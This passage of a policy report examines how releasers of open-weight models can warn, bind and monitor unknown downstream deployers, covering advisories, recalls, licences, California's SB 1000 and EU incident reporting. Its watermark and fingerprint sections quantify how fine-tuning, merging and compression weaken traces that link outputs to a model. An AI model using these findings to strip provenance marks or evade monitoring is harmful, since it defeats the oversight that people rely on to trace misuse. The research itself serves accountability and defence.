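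When the warning arrives, D still has to test its own file for the fault. D could do this in an afternoon if A attached a few hundred sample prescriptions with the correct answers to the warning.

D can also protect its patients without a new model, by programming its software to flag any dose without a leading zero or by telling doctors to check those doses by hand. A short warning that reaches D this week may therefore do more good than a corrected model that arrives in six months.

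Developers can also reach unknown users through the software that runs the model. In spring 2024 the developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models, found that many converted files, including versions of Meta's Llama 3, were splitting text into tokens incorrectly. They changed the program to warn anyone who loaded a file without the necessary label and suggest regenerating it. They didn't need to know who had the files, but this worked because the program could detect the missing label. The tendency to misread doses is spread across billions of weights, so no program can detect it just by inspecting the file.

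### Security advisories

An open-source project such as Drupal can warn people it doesn't know by publishing a security advisory, which typically has an identification number and a list of affected versions. Other companies' scanning tools compare these lists with the software their customers have installed and alert those with an affected version.

This depends on customers having an accurate list of their software's components. Most people who upload models to Hugging Face don't name a parent model, so a scanner at clinic D may be unable to connect C's file with A's advisory. Affected versions of a model are also hard to list. Software maintainers can usually identify which versions contain the faulty code, such as 2.0 to 2.14. A could name its own releases, but would have to test each model derived from them to know which ones misread doses and how often.

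Repairs are harder to pass on as well. A software patch may change a dozen lines, and someone with a modified copy can often make the same change. A's repair is a new set of weights, W′. If B used low-rank adaptation, it could add its old correction to W′, but it trained that correction to work with W. The combination may not work well, so B would have to repeat its tests. If B changed all the weights, it would probably have to redo its fine-tuning on W′.

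Many software users ignore advisories even when the fix is easy. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a component of many Java programs, disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over servers. Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components, reported in 2024 that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Model users will probably do no better, because they have worse tools and more work to do.

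### Recalls

Car manufacturers in the United States must write to the owners of recalled cars. They can find people who bought the cars second-hand because the states keep registration records. No similar records exist for model weights, and a government could hardly create them without requiring people to register the software on their own computers.

Products for small children are a closer comparison. American makers of cribs, high chairs and similar goods must include a postage-paid registration card, and may use the details only for recalls and safety alerts. Parents can use the crib without returning the card. A could likewise invite people to leave an email address for safety warnings, but let them download the model without one. This should also avoid the difficulty with the EU's open-source exemption, which arises when a developer requires personal data in exchange for the model.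 B and C could copy the invitation onto their own pages, and D might then sign up to A's list directly.

When sellers don't know who their customers are, they rely on press releases and notices in shops, with poor results. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that consumers had returned, repaired or otherwise dealt with only about 6% of the recalled products in their hands. Recalls of model weights face further obstacles. D may not know that its model came from A, whereas a parent can read the maker's name on a crib. A can't offer D a refund, as a crib maker could, because D paid nothing. A also has no reliable count of the copies in use, so it can't reliably tell how well a recall is going, as a crib maker can from its sales figures.

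### The duty to warn through intermediaries

Colorado's new law leaves existing product liability law in place, so a developer that owes no notice under it might still owe one under tort law, which lets injured people sue. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law, says that a seller must warn of a danger discovered after sale if a reasonable person would. It lists four considerations:

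1. The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume they don't know of the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

In the case of the misread doses, the first and fourth favour a duty, since an overdose can kill and a web page costs almost nothing. The second and third weigh against a duty to write to D but support a duty to write to B if B is on A's list. A court might therefore expect A to email the modifiers it knows and post a public warning. That would be sensible, but not every state follows this rule, and it is unsettled whether courts would treat freely downloadable weights as a product that someone has sold.

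Tort law also lets some suppliers warn an intermediary instead of the final user. A drug company usually satisfies its duty by warning doctors, who know their patients and decide what to prescribe. A company that sells chemicals in bulk can often rely on industrial customers to warn their workers, if that reliance is reasonable.

B looks like such an intermediary, because it knows that its model is for medical notes and could explain the danger to its users. But the chemical company chose its customer and can judge that customer's competence, whereas A may know only B's username. C may know about compression but nothing about medicine, and it has not promised anyone that it will pass on warnings. The comparison works much better for a software vendor that builds A's model into a product and sells it to clinics, because the vendor has a list of its customers and its own legal reasons to warn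 them.

### Whether people adopt corrected versions

Nobody seems to have measured how many users of an open-weight model switch to the corrected version when its developer fixes a fault, and download counts aren't enough to tell. A few well-known cases suggest that whether users switch depends on what they gain from it.

The llama.cpp warning was about a fault that made models perform worse, so users wanted the fix, and people who maintained popular converted files rebuilt them. By contrast, many users of the image generator Stable Diffusion stayed with version 1.5 after version 2.0 came out in November 2022. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data more strictly than before, and these users complained that the new model was worse, particularly at drawing people. Clinic D would probably want a model that reads doses correctly, unless the correction also makes the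 model slower or breaks the clinic's software.

Withdrawing a model has had little effect on determined users. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining publicly that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. People who had already copied the weights uploaded them again, knowing that the test had been missed.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how slowly a warning can take effect. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported finding images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied the model's training images. They recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5, where feasible, unless those models had added safeguards. The company Runway removed its widely used copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, without a public explanation. Other users uploaded a replica, so programs that relied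 on the model kept working.

Some users could receive a correction without doing anything. Hugging Face's standard software normally checks for newer files when it loads a model by name over the internet, so if C replaced its file, a clinic that loaded the model this way would get the new one the next time it started the program. D's server runs a saved copy, so it would not get the new file. D may have good reason to prefer this, because automatic updates would also deliver C's mistakes, and a clinic that had spent weeks testing one version would be running another without knowing it.

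## Licence terms as a way to bind unknown deployers

Firm A may never learn that clinic D exists, but it can attach licence conditions to the model file that D runs. Suppose A's licence required every user to check A's page for safety warnings, and every modifier to pass that requirement on. D would then have a duty to look for the warning about misread doses. Such terms could partly replace the contracts that closed developers sign with their customers, but only if the terms reached D, a court would enforce them, and A could find out when someone broke them.

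### How a licence could bind strangers

A licence of this kind relies on four clauses:

1. An acceptance clause makes clicking a button, downloading the files or using the model count as agreement.
2. Use restrictions list purposes for which nobody may use the model.
3. A pass-on clause requires anyone who shares the model, changed or not, to attach the same terms.
4. A termination clause lets the releaser end the permission of someone who breaks the terms.

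If B and C both obey the pass-on clause, D finds A's terms on C's page, but if C leaves them out, D never sees them. The GNU General Public License (GPL) partly solves this problem by automatically giving everyone who receives a copy permission from the original authors, whoever supplied the copy. A could write the same rule into its licence so that C's omission would not free D from A's conditions, but D could hardly follow terms it had never read.

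### What current licences require

The licences in common use differ greatly in how much they ask of later users.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Duties of anyone who shares the model | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | No clause |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files | The copyright permission is irrevocable, but the patent permission ends if the user sues over patents in the work |
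| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, used for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A list that includes giving medical advice | Put the same restrictions in its own agreements and tell users about them | The releaser may restrict use that breaks the terms |
| Llama 4 Community License | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy | Include the agreement and display "Built with Llama" | Meta may terminate for any breach, and the user must then delete the model |

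MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences written for ordinary software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use, because section 2 grants broad rights and section 4 lists everything a redistributor must do. It also mistakenly cites section 9 as saying that users need not accept the licence. Apache's section 9 covers warranties, and the rule comes from section 9 of version 3 of the GPL, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software also forbids licences from discriminating between fields of use, so a licence that banned medical uses would not qualify as open source.

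Some developers release a model under a permissive licence and ask users to accept separate terms. The Swiss model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the Apache 2.0 licence, but people who download it from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable use policy, and the platform records their agreement. This may bind the person who agrees, but that person can still share the model under Apache 2.0 with someone who never sees the policy. The developers do not claim that the arrangement is legally sufficient.

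OpenRAIL licences, the best-known responsible-AI licences, go furthest in requiring users to pass terms on. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), the OpenRAIL licence for BigCode's code-writing model requires anyone who shares a modified version of the model to impose the same or similar use restrictions and to supply a model card at least as good as the original. If A used this licence, B and C would each have to give their users a model card of that standard, which is more than most laws require of them.

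Under Stable Diffusion's licence, users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, which is close to what A would want after fixing a fault. Many users still stayed with version 1.5, though a court might regard version 2.0 as a different model rather than an update.

Meta's licence treats any use of the model as acceptance, so someone who gets a copy from a stranger has supposedly agreed too. Its acceptable use policy forbids deployers from concealing known dangers of their systems from end users. If D ran a Llama derivative and knew about the misread doses, it would have to tell its users. None of the four licences requires D to find out about such dangers.

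Many other custom terms protect the developer's business more than the public. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists limits on commercial use and on volume, branding requirements, and bans on using a model to develop a competing one.

### Which models carry which licence

Most models with a stated licence have one that allows any use. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found about 2.5 times as many Hugging Face projects under Apache 2.0 as under MIT, the next most common licence, with the OpenRAIL family third. In April 2025, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted the licences of about 605,000 models and found that 63% were permissive and 19% were written for machine learning. About half of models have no licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*.

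The leading developers' licences are not much stricter. In 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3 and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. None of these licences restricts harmful uses.

Licence terms in 2026 vary, even among models from the same developer. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) compares eight developers, including Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia, and finds that several release models in the same family on the same day under both permissive and restrictive licences. Mistral, for example, licenses some of its models on terms that forbid supplying them commercially. The terms of small releases vary as much. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) recorded the licences of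 a group of small decision-making models on 19 November 2026. The group included seven under Apache 2.0, one under MIT, three under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, and two with no stated licence.

A developer that wants to bind deployers it doesn't know therefore can't use the licences that other developers know best. It also loses some users with each term it adds, because a company that builds on many models would rather not have its lawyers read a custom agreement for each one.

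### Whether the terms reach later recipients

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested whether use restrictions survive as people modify models. They took a snapshot of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and reconstructed about 1.03 million links between models and their derivatives. They identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. The share of descendants whose licences still showed such a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps:

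share with a visible restriction ≈ 2^(−steps ÷ 1.31)

By this formula, 59% of models one step from the original still show a restriction, as do 35% of those two steps away and under 3% of those seven steps away. C's file is two steps from A's, so if A had restricted harmful uses, D would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding any such restriction on C's page.

The method was fairly generous to uploaders. Where a page gave only the name of a standard licence, Xu and colleagues used that licence's usual text, so C would have passed by naming the right licence without including its text. Their software's licence classifications matched carefully checked human labels on 95% of a sample of 200. But they left out repositories with restricted access, which may have excluded some releasers who make users accept terms before downloading.

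Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public evidence which kind of terms applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% of those seven steps away. They call the depth at which the figure falls below 20% the "governance horizon", and place it at seven steps. Readers could wrongly take the name to mean that models closer to the original have clear terms, when most fail the test after a single step. However, the test is strict, because a model with a clear licence of its own fails if any of its ancestors lacks one.

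Merging models adds a smaller problem. When someone merged models with restrictive licences, the result had a permissive licence 4.5% of the time, or 6.6% if at least one of the original models had no restrictions.

Licence terms seem to persist better in ordinary software than in AI models. Xu and colleagues scored the licences of Python packages that depend, directly or through other packages, on software under the GPL. Average restrictiveness fell by about half after one step and then levelled off instead of continuing towards zero. They attribute this difference to software packages naming their components in a machine-readable form, whereas a model's weights contain no record of the terms on its parent. The two measures are different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

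They also simulated some remedies. A rule that derivatives inherit their parents' terms hardly helped until compliance was nearly universal among models with missing licences, because many of these models have no ancestor with known terms. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, helped at lower rates of compliance. At 75% compliance, the horizon moved to about 20 steps on average. Part of this gain is artificial, since the simulation treats a default label as settling a model's terms even if the label is wrong.

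People also drop licence terms when they build models into software. Jewitt and colleagues traced popular models into 136,375 projects on GitHub. They compared licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application, and judged that 35.5% broke the model's terms. In 85% of these cases, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications that used models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that kind.

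The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Jewitt and colleagues found a rate of 3.2% when they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, and 1.1% when they applied the rules from an earlier study. They rightly argue that those older rules ignore the use restrictions in AI licences. But an application may contain only a line of code that fetches the model from its releaser's page, where the original terms still appear, and its programmer can reasonably put her own code under MIT. The study is better evidence that people who use these applications rarely see the model's restrictions than that a third of the applications are unlawful.

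People often fail to meet even the simplest duty to pass licence terms on. Permissive licences require little more than keeping a short licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checked 4,077 models labelled with such licences and found that 95.8% did not include the full text. Among applications built on models that had both the text and the notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study included the text and notice for their own code, so programmers seem to follow the custom for code but not for models.

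Some uploaders replace the parent model's licence altogether. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found derivatives released under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, even though their parent models' licences forbade it. Most of these uploaders have probably never read the parent's licence, and nobody at the platform compares the two licences.

### Whether the terms are enforceable

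A could try to enforce its terms under contract law or copyright law. A contract binds only those who agree to it. If B clicked "I accept", A can probably hold B to the terms, but D made no agreement with A. Meta treats using the model as agreeing to its terms. However, American courts usually look for evidence that users had reasonable notice of the terms, and D had no such notice if C left them out.

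Copyright would suit A better because it applies to everyone. Nobody may copy a protected work without permission, so A could attach conditions to its permission and sue anyone who copied the work without meeting them. An American appeals court accepted this approach for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

But copyright may not protect model weights. In the United States, a work needs a human author and some creativity, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work and expense are not enough. People choose a model's training data, design and training methods, but a computer program calculates the weights. A's best argument is that those choices shape the weights, as a photographer's choices shape a picture that a camera records. The counterargument is that nobody at A chose any of the weights or could say what most of them do.

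Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), conclude that model weights are largely not copyrightable, so it is unclear whether a developer who releases them has anything to license. They note that people constantly break these terms, but no developer had sued for damages or an injunction when they wrote. They also think contract claims may fail, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that amount to control over copying. They think bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable than bans on building competing models.

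Copyright might not help A enforce its use restrictions even if it did protect weights. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court considered a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms prohibited. The court held that breaking such a term infringes copyright only if the term concerns something copyright controls, such as copying or distribution. A ban on giving medical advice looks more like the game's rule against automatic play than like a limit on copying. The duty to pass terms on concerns distribution, so A is more likely to be able to enforce it through copyright.

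If Henderson and Lemley are right, a missing licence is also less dangerous for users. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* warns that people who rely on a licence label without the full text may be infringing copyright. That could be true of the code published with a model, but not of the weights if no copyright exists in them. Other legal systems may reach different answers. EU law, for example, has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and it is unclear whether weights qualify.

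Henderson and Lemley don't think courts should make these terms enforceable, because that would let developers hamper researchers and competitors as well as criminals. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Supporters of responsible-AI licences can answer that legislatures are slow and that a term can be useful without being enforceable. Businesses do take licences seriously. Cooley calls the licence the first legal issue for many organisations considering an open-weight model, and a hospital's lawyers would probably reject a model whose licence forbids medical advice. But the deployers influenced in this way were likely to be careful anyway.

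### Whether the releaser can detect a breach

A can find some breaches without seeing how anyone uses the model. If B uploads a derivative without A's terms, anyone can see the omission on a public page, and A could use software to search thousands of such pages for derivatives that name its model as their parent. A could then write to B through the platform. Terms about sharing are therefore much easier to police than terms about private use, where A would need a complaint, a leak or a news report to learn of a breach.

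A developer that finds a breach of its licence can end the deployer's permission to use the model but cannot take back the deployer's copy. Losing permission matters to a company that fears a lawsuit or wants to keep its customers' trust, but it matters very little to someone who is already using the model to commit fraud.

### California's duty to revoke permission

California nevertheless made licences part of a regulatory scheme. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires developers of image, video and audio generators to put a hidden disclosure in the output showing where it came from. Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act* reproduces the original licensing clause, which required developers to bind licensees by contract to keep the disclosure feature. A developer who knew that a licensee had removed the feature had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee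 then had to stop using the system.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to systems with more than a million monthly users. A developer that had already released a model under Apache 2.0 had no obvious way to comply, because it had given irrevocable permission to use the model.

SB 1000, the bill to amend the Act, was by then well advanced. An early version shortened the deadline to 48 hours. The June version set it at 72 hours, applied it only to an "identifiable" licensee, and stated that developers did not have to monitor or investigate their licensees. It still required developers to reserve the right to terminate in their licences, and to use that right. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) says these changes were meant to fit common licensing practices. The bill also removed the million-user threshold, bringing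 in small developers and hobbyists. The industry group TechNet told the committee that the bill still left model developers to police their customers' compliance.

Later in June, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in opposing the termination duty. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, because people who build on a component need to know that nobody can withdraw it. They also called the duty unnecessary because the law already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. They preferred the approach of an EU code of practice on transparency, which, as GitHub describes it, requires releasers only to document good practice for downstream users.

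The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, disagreed strongly. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, made three main points on its behalf:

1. The companies' generative AI systems are not open source, so the bill threatened no open-source licence in actual use.
2. Permissive licences allow a distributor to add terms, so a company could use MIT and add a clause that satisfies California.
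3. The GPL already ends a person's permission automatically if they break its terms, and forbids distribution by anyone who cannot obey both the licence and the law.

Kühn's first point, that most open-weight models do not meet the usual definition of open source, is correct but does little to answer the coalition's difficulty, which comes from the wording of the licence. The licence is equally irrevocable whether or not the developer has published its training data. Black Forest Labs itself released the image model FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0 in 2024.

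The second point is correct for new releases, but it does not help with models already published under an irrevocable licence. The added term would also remove the certainty that led people to choose MIT. The GPL ends permission when someone breaks its own terms. Kühn reaches the same result for a breach of California's law only through the clause that stops distribution altogether, which would not reassure a coalition that wants to keep distributing models.

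WITNESS's *Statement of Support for SB 1000* (2026) gives the best argument for the duty. WITNESS, which helps people record and verify evidence of abuses, argued in August that once a licensee has removed the disclosure, the developer's own compliance protects nobody and only ending the licence can stop that licensee. This overlooks the coalition's point about modifiers, because with the user threshold gone, anyone who produced a modified generator and made it available to the public would owe the disclosure directly. But WITNESS had found a real gap for licensees such as an advertising agency that modified a generator for its own staff and published only the pictures. The agency would probably not count as a provider, because the public could not use its system.

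### What California enacted

The final text is a compromise, and some descriptions of the earlier drafts no longer apply. The governor's deadline was 30 September 2026, and SB 1000 became law that day, with immediate effect. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the enacted version, in which a developer no longer has to put particular terms in its licence or revoke anyone's permission. It works as follows:

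1. When it provides a licence, the developer tells the licensee about the licensee's obligations under the Act.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours from the discovery to choose between two responses. It can terminate the licensee's permission, or it can send a notice of the breach that also explains the reporting rule in step 4.
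3. A licensee who receives the notice must either make the system comply or stop using it and making it available, including any copies and modified versions. It must tell the developer which it did within 96 hours of receiving the notice.
4. If the developer hears nothing, or hears that the licensee did neither, it reports the licensee to the attorney general.

The Act adds that none of this requires a developer to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire" into what licensees do with the system.

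Suppose A also publishes an image generator, and H, an advertising agency in Los Angeles, removes the disclosure. A journalist sends A proof at 9 a.m. on Monday. A has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to act. If A's notice reaches H at 9 a.m. on Thursday, H has until 9 a.m. the following Monday to reply. If H doesn't reply, A reports H to the attorney general, though the Act sets no deadline for that report.

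The choice in step 2 removes the conflict with open-source licences, because a releaser can send the notice even after granting irrevocable permission. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the change as replacing revocation with notice, remedy and reporting. The change is close to what the coalition wanted, except that A must still write to particular licensees and report those who refuse to comply.

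The notice also avoids most of the doubts about enforcing licences. H must stop or repair the system because the statute requires it, so the attorney general need not prove that copyright protects the weights or that H clicked "I accept". Henderson and Lemley recommend roughly this approach. Termination looks weaker. An earlier draft required a licensee to stop once the developer had ended its permission, but the enacted duty applies only to a licensee who "receives a notice". If A terminated H's permission without sending a notice, H might argue that it had no duty under step 3, and A would again have to rely on its licence.

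The penalties also changed. The Build, a software blog, noticed in August that the clause for suing licensees referred to a subdivision that no longer contained their duties. The enacted text drops that clause, so H appears to face the general penalty of $5,000 per violation. The Act imposes penalties for each day of a violation on developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, but that provision does not mention licensees. The Act also ends any lawsuit begun under the old version over conduct that the new one allows. A releaser that failed to revoke a licence in August therefore faces little legal risk if the new rules permit what it did.

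A can do all of this without knowing most of its users. It can put the notice of obligations in its licence file, though it is unclear whether that is enough for someone who gets the model from another uploader without the file. An anonymous modifier creates no duty for A. But the Act does not define "identifiable", and A may know a modifier only by a Hugging Face username. Since A can still message that person, the cautious course is to do so.

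Like any rule based on actual knowledge, this one gives A a reason not to look. The Build went further and claimed that someone who publishes under a permissive licence has no licensees in the relevant sense. That seems wrong, since Apache 2.0 expressly grants permission to each person who uses the work. But the practical result is much the same, because if nobody tells A about H, the duty never begins and H can go on publishing unmarked pictures.

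Another part of SB 1000 could make it harder for A to identify its licensees. It bars developers from making access to their systems depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply" with the Act. Read literally, this might prevent A from requiring an email address before a download, because the Act doesn't oblige A to know who its users are. The same reading could also make the sign-up pages of many commercial AI services unlawful, so a court may well prefer a narrower one. Until a court does, A would be safer inviting people to leave an address than requiring one.

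## Monitoring misuse without seeing use

Suppose a gang downloads firm A's model, runs it on a rented server and uses it to write thousands of messages to patients. The messages appear to come from clinic D and ask for bank details. Dealing with this involves four tasks: noticing the misuse, tracing it to a model, identifying the people responsible and stopping them.

| Task | Closed developer, for its own service | Releaser, for a downloaded copy |
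|---|---|---|
| Notice the misuse | Often, by screening prompts and answers | Only if it becomes public or someone reports it |
| Trace it to a model | Yes, if the logs still exist | Sometimes, by testing the text or the model |
| Identify the people | Partly, from account and payment details that may be false | Almost never |
| Stop them | Yes, by suspending the account | No |

Anthropic performed all four tasks in a case it described in November 2025. Its staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and warned organisations under attack. Anthropic attributed the campaign against about thirty targets to a Chinese state-sponsored group but didn't name any individuals. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the releaser would have had no logs to examine, and the victims would probably have been the first to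 notice the attack.

Usage data does not reliably reveal what a user intends, according to Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, which summarises a report by the American standards agency NIST. A request for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill looks the same whether a clinic or a gang sends it.

The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It mostly collects problems rather than methods. It covers the monitoring of particular AI systems and leaves out the spread of models, so it offers only a little direct guidance.

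Still, A faces several of these problems. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors this and passes the information on. Even a willing deployer may be unable to share it, because its logs contain personal data or its contracts promise confidentiality. One workshop participant asked how to monitor a system with no outside connection, which is D's situation. Another complained that efforts to track AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage.

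### What the EU Code requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, is for developers of models with systemic risk. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after it goes on the market and gather information about its capabilities, behaviour and effects. This monitoring is meant to check whether the model's risks are still acceptable, not to catch every person who misuses it.

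Signatories must take eleven example methods into account, but the Code doesn't make any one of them compulsory. A could use most of them without knowing its deployers. It could, for instance:

- collect feedback from users and offer an anonymous way to report problems;
- pay people who find faults;
- watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media;
- support outside research on the model;
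- collect information about breaches of its licence and the incidents that follow.

Another method is to analyse inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, which A could do on its own paid service. Downloadable weights come up only in the description of one method, which concerns features that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning. The example given there is models whose weights are not public.

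The Code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Publishing the weights is one way to provide this access. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which A may have made for its own tests but not released.

Incident reporting comes under Commitment 9. A would have to consider the same monitoring methods and also review police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases. It would have to tell modifiers, downstream providers and users how to report serious incidents. When A becomes aware that its model was involved in one, it must send a first report to the AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm:

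| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, A must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and should include the inputs that led to the harm. A would rarely have these for a private copy, but the Code requires information only to the best of the developer's knowledge. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal reads this as a duty to report what the developer knows and record what is missing.

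A must report once it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. If a newspaper reports on Monday that the people who broke into a hospital's network used "a model based on A's", A probably has until Saturday to report. The deadline in California's rule on removed disclosures also starts when a developer learns of a removal, but that rule expressly exempts developers from looking for removals. The Code requires A to look in places open to it, so ignorance is a weaker defence under the Code.

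Under the Code's glossary, monitoring lasts until the developer retires the model from the market. If A deleted the model's page because the model was dangerous, its monitoring duty could end while thousands of copies remained in use. However, the incident commitment covers the "entire model lifecycle", so A might still have to report incidents it heard about.

Signing the Code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. By August 2025, no major Chinese developer had signed, and Meta had refused to. The Act itself still requires those companies to track and report serious incidents if their models have systemic risk.

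### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. In a common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, with a new division at each step. The software makes green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can then test a passage by counting them:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the passage, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If γ is 0.25, an ordinary passage of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A passage with 80 has a z of 4.9, and a score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million ordinary passages.

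A closed developer can apply the watermark on its servers as the model chooses each token. People who run A's model themselves control that step and can leave the watermark out. A therefore has to build the watermark into the weights, either by training the model to imitate watermarked text or by adding secret random changes to some of the weights. Anyone who later changes the weights may damage the watermark.

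In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) measured how much modifying a model weakens its watermark. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it in various ways, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages in which they could still detect the watermark, for two of the watermarking methods. "Green tokens" is the design above, trained into the model, and GaussMark adds random changes to the weights.

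| Change to the model | Green tokens | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 75% | 69% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

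C's compression would probably leave A's watermark intact, but B's fine-tuning might not. The results in the mathematics row are too encouraging, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested those models on news articles. Detection dropped much more when the models wrote about mathematics. If medical fine-tuning has a similar effect, the watermark in B's model would be weakest in the medical notes that B's users produce.

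The threshold used for these detection rates also wrongly flags 5% of unwatermarked text. Suppose A tests 10,000 suspicious messages, of which 200 came from a fine-tuned version of its model. At a detection rate of 35%, A would correctly flag 70 of them and wrongly flag 490 others, so only one in eight flagged messages would be from its model.

A could tell much more reliably whether the gang used the fine-tuned model if it knew that many messages came from the same source. Out of 100 messages, it would expect to flag about 35 if the gang used the model and about five if it didn't. Even a weakened watermark could therefore help investigators link a large fraud campaign to a model, provided the messages were not near copies of each other, but it would be nearly useless for tracing a single threatening letter.

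Newer watermarks have the same weakness. *OpenStamp* (2026) presents a method that changes a model's last layer and reports that it withstands fine-tuning better than three older methods, although all of them fade. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) then tested OpenStamp on two models with about 7 billion weights each. Detection stayed between 85.6% and 94.8% after compression or the removal of 30% of the weights. But after 500 steps of low-rank fine-tuning on web text, detection fell to 28.8% for one model and 11.6% for the other.

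Shekhar and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, which makes detection harder than in the earlier study. They had no false alarms in 500 unwatermarked passages per model. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, but that is far below 5%.

More training on watermarked text may help. Gloaguen and colleagues taught a watermark to GPT-2, a small and very old model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, they could detect the watermark in 84% of passages, compared with 73% for the usual training. They warn that the method would be expensive for larger models and might not work as well. Other researchers are trying to improve the quality of watermarked text (*MarkTune*, 2025) or the watermark's resistance to merging (*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, 2026).

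Few open-weight developers seem to have tried any of this. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models and several image and video generators, and found no mention of watermarks or other ways to trace a model. Some developers may use such methods without reporting them. But a watermark would only help trace output to the model, not to the person running it, since everyone who runs the same file produces the same pattern.

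### Fingerprints and tests of parentage

Other methods identify the model rather than its text. They require access to the model, either to send it prompts or to examine its weights.

A developer can train its model to give a particular strange answer to a secret prompt. If a company sells a service that it claims to have built itself, the developer can send the prompt to check whether the service uses its model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that such a fingerprint lasted through extensive fine-tuning. It probably lasts longer than a text watermark because ordinary training data rarely contains the secret prompt, so fine-tuning does little to change the model's answer to it.

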